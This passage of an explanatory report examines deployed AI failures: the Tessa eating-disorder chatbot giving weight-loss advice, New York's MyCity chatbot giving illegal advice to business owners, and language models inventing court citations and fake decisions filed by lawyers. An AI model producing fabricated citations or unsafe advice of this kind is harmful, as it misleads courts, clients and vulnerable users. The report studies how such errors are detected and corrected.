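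The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, told Cheddar that it put the chatbot Tessa on its website in February 2022. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that a "systems upgrade" by Cass that year let Tessa generate new answers. Cass's chief executive said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that she would not have approved it.

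There were warnings before the failure became public. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder organisation complained that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Someone quickly removed that wording. Cass said it was part of the script, but the original designers denied writing it. Cass says that NEDA reported another unsuitable answer from the generative feature in early 2023, and that the problem was fixed at once. NEDA's chief executive said she did not know which incident Cass meant. Fixing individual answers did not establish whether the system as a whole had become unsafe.

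In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, tried Tessa after hearing that NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting the chatbot. Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day. NEDA took the chatbot down less than 24 hours after she sent screenshots. But at least five months had passed since the upgrade by then, so NEDA's quick response to her complaint is little evidence of how quickly it could detect a problem.

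NEDA told Cheddar that someone had "hacked" the chatbot, while NEDA's chief executive blamed an unapproved change by Cass. Maxwell pointed out, Gizmodo reported, that outsiders could not tell how many of Tessa's 2,500 users had received harmful advice.

The upgrade probably explains the dieting advice, but not every bad reply. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based because it already used an AI algorithm to respond to users. Chan and colleagues write that the algorithm judged whether a comment was positive or negative, which helped select a prewritten reply. Tessa could therefore choose the wrong reply even before the upgrade, and afterward it could also write harmful ones.

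### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand city rules. At launch, the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages (The City, 2024).

About five months later, The Markup (2024), a news organisation that had tested the chatbot, reported that it gave employers and shop owners illegal advice, including that employers could take workers' tips and that restaurants could refuse cash. The city had required businesses to accept cash since 2020, so a recent change in the law cannot explain the answer about cash, and the chatbot had probably been making that mistake since launch.

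The journalists asked basic questions. City lawyers could have prepared a similar list, with the correct answers, and run it before launch, much as Alaska's court system tests its probate assistant with a fixed set of questions.

The Associated Press (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas", but he left it online. The city added a warning that users should check the answers against the linked pages and not treat them as legal advice. This left users to catch the errors, although a restaurant owner who asks whether she may refuse cash does so because she does not know the rule.

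The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict which questions the chatbot would accept, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and proposed removing it to save money. A member of his transition team had seen the earlier reporting. The chatbot was gone by 4 February, 22 months after journalists first exposed its errors. Most of the delay came after the errors were public, so better detection would not have shortened it. The Markup found it hard to know whether any business followed the false advice.

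### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings show that errors can get through even when a qualified professional has a duty to check. These errors can occur without any change in the AI system, because language models have produced fake citations since lawyers began using them.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the court and the opposing lawyers questioned these citations, the two lawyers who had cited them first defended them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

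Almost three years after that widely reported case, the large law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion with invented citations in a New York bankruptcy court. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) implies a filing date of 8 April 2026, while The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* gives 9 April. The firm required two training modules on AI and told its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". In a letter to the judge, quoted in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026), it admitted that staff had not followed its AI policy and that its separate citation review had also missed the errors.

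The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's court filing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Sullivan & Cromwell learned of the problem on 16 April and apologised two days later, with a list of about 40 corrections, some of them for ordinary human mistakes. By then it had rechecked all its filings in the case and found no further errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). The firm also said it was considering improvements to its training and review.

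In another New York case, a lawyer relied on AI to check his work. Of the 60 cases he cited in a June 2025 brief, 14 did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) explains that he had run the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the judge demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, and so did a brief he tried to file afterwards. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case because of his conduct.

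Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the database that includes the Mata case. The database listed 1,455 cases worldwide on 17 May 2026. According to Vaquill, a legal data company, it listed 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026.

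These counts can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI. For the 587 US entries involving lawyers, the rate would be about 0.6% if they came from 100,000 such filings and about 0.006% if they came from 10 million.

The count of errors is also incomplete. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. He cannot count errors that lawyers caught before filing or that no court noticed. The increase since 2024 could mean that more lawyers use AI, that opponents check citations more carefully, or that judges more often write about what they find.

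The database probably also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresentations of real cases and 20% false quotations. A quick search can show that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real decision to discover that a brief misrepresents it.

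Courts also have a safeguard that most chatbot services lack, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for mistakes. Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, exposed Sullivan & Cromwell's errors within about a week. MyCity's users had no opponent checking the chatbot's answers, and journalists took about five months to expose its mistakes.
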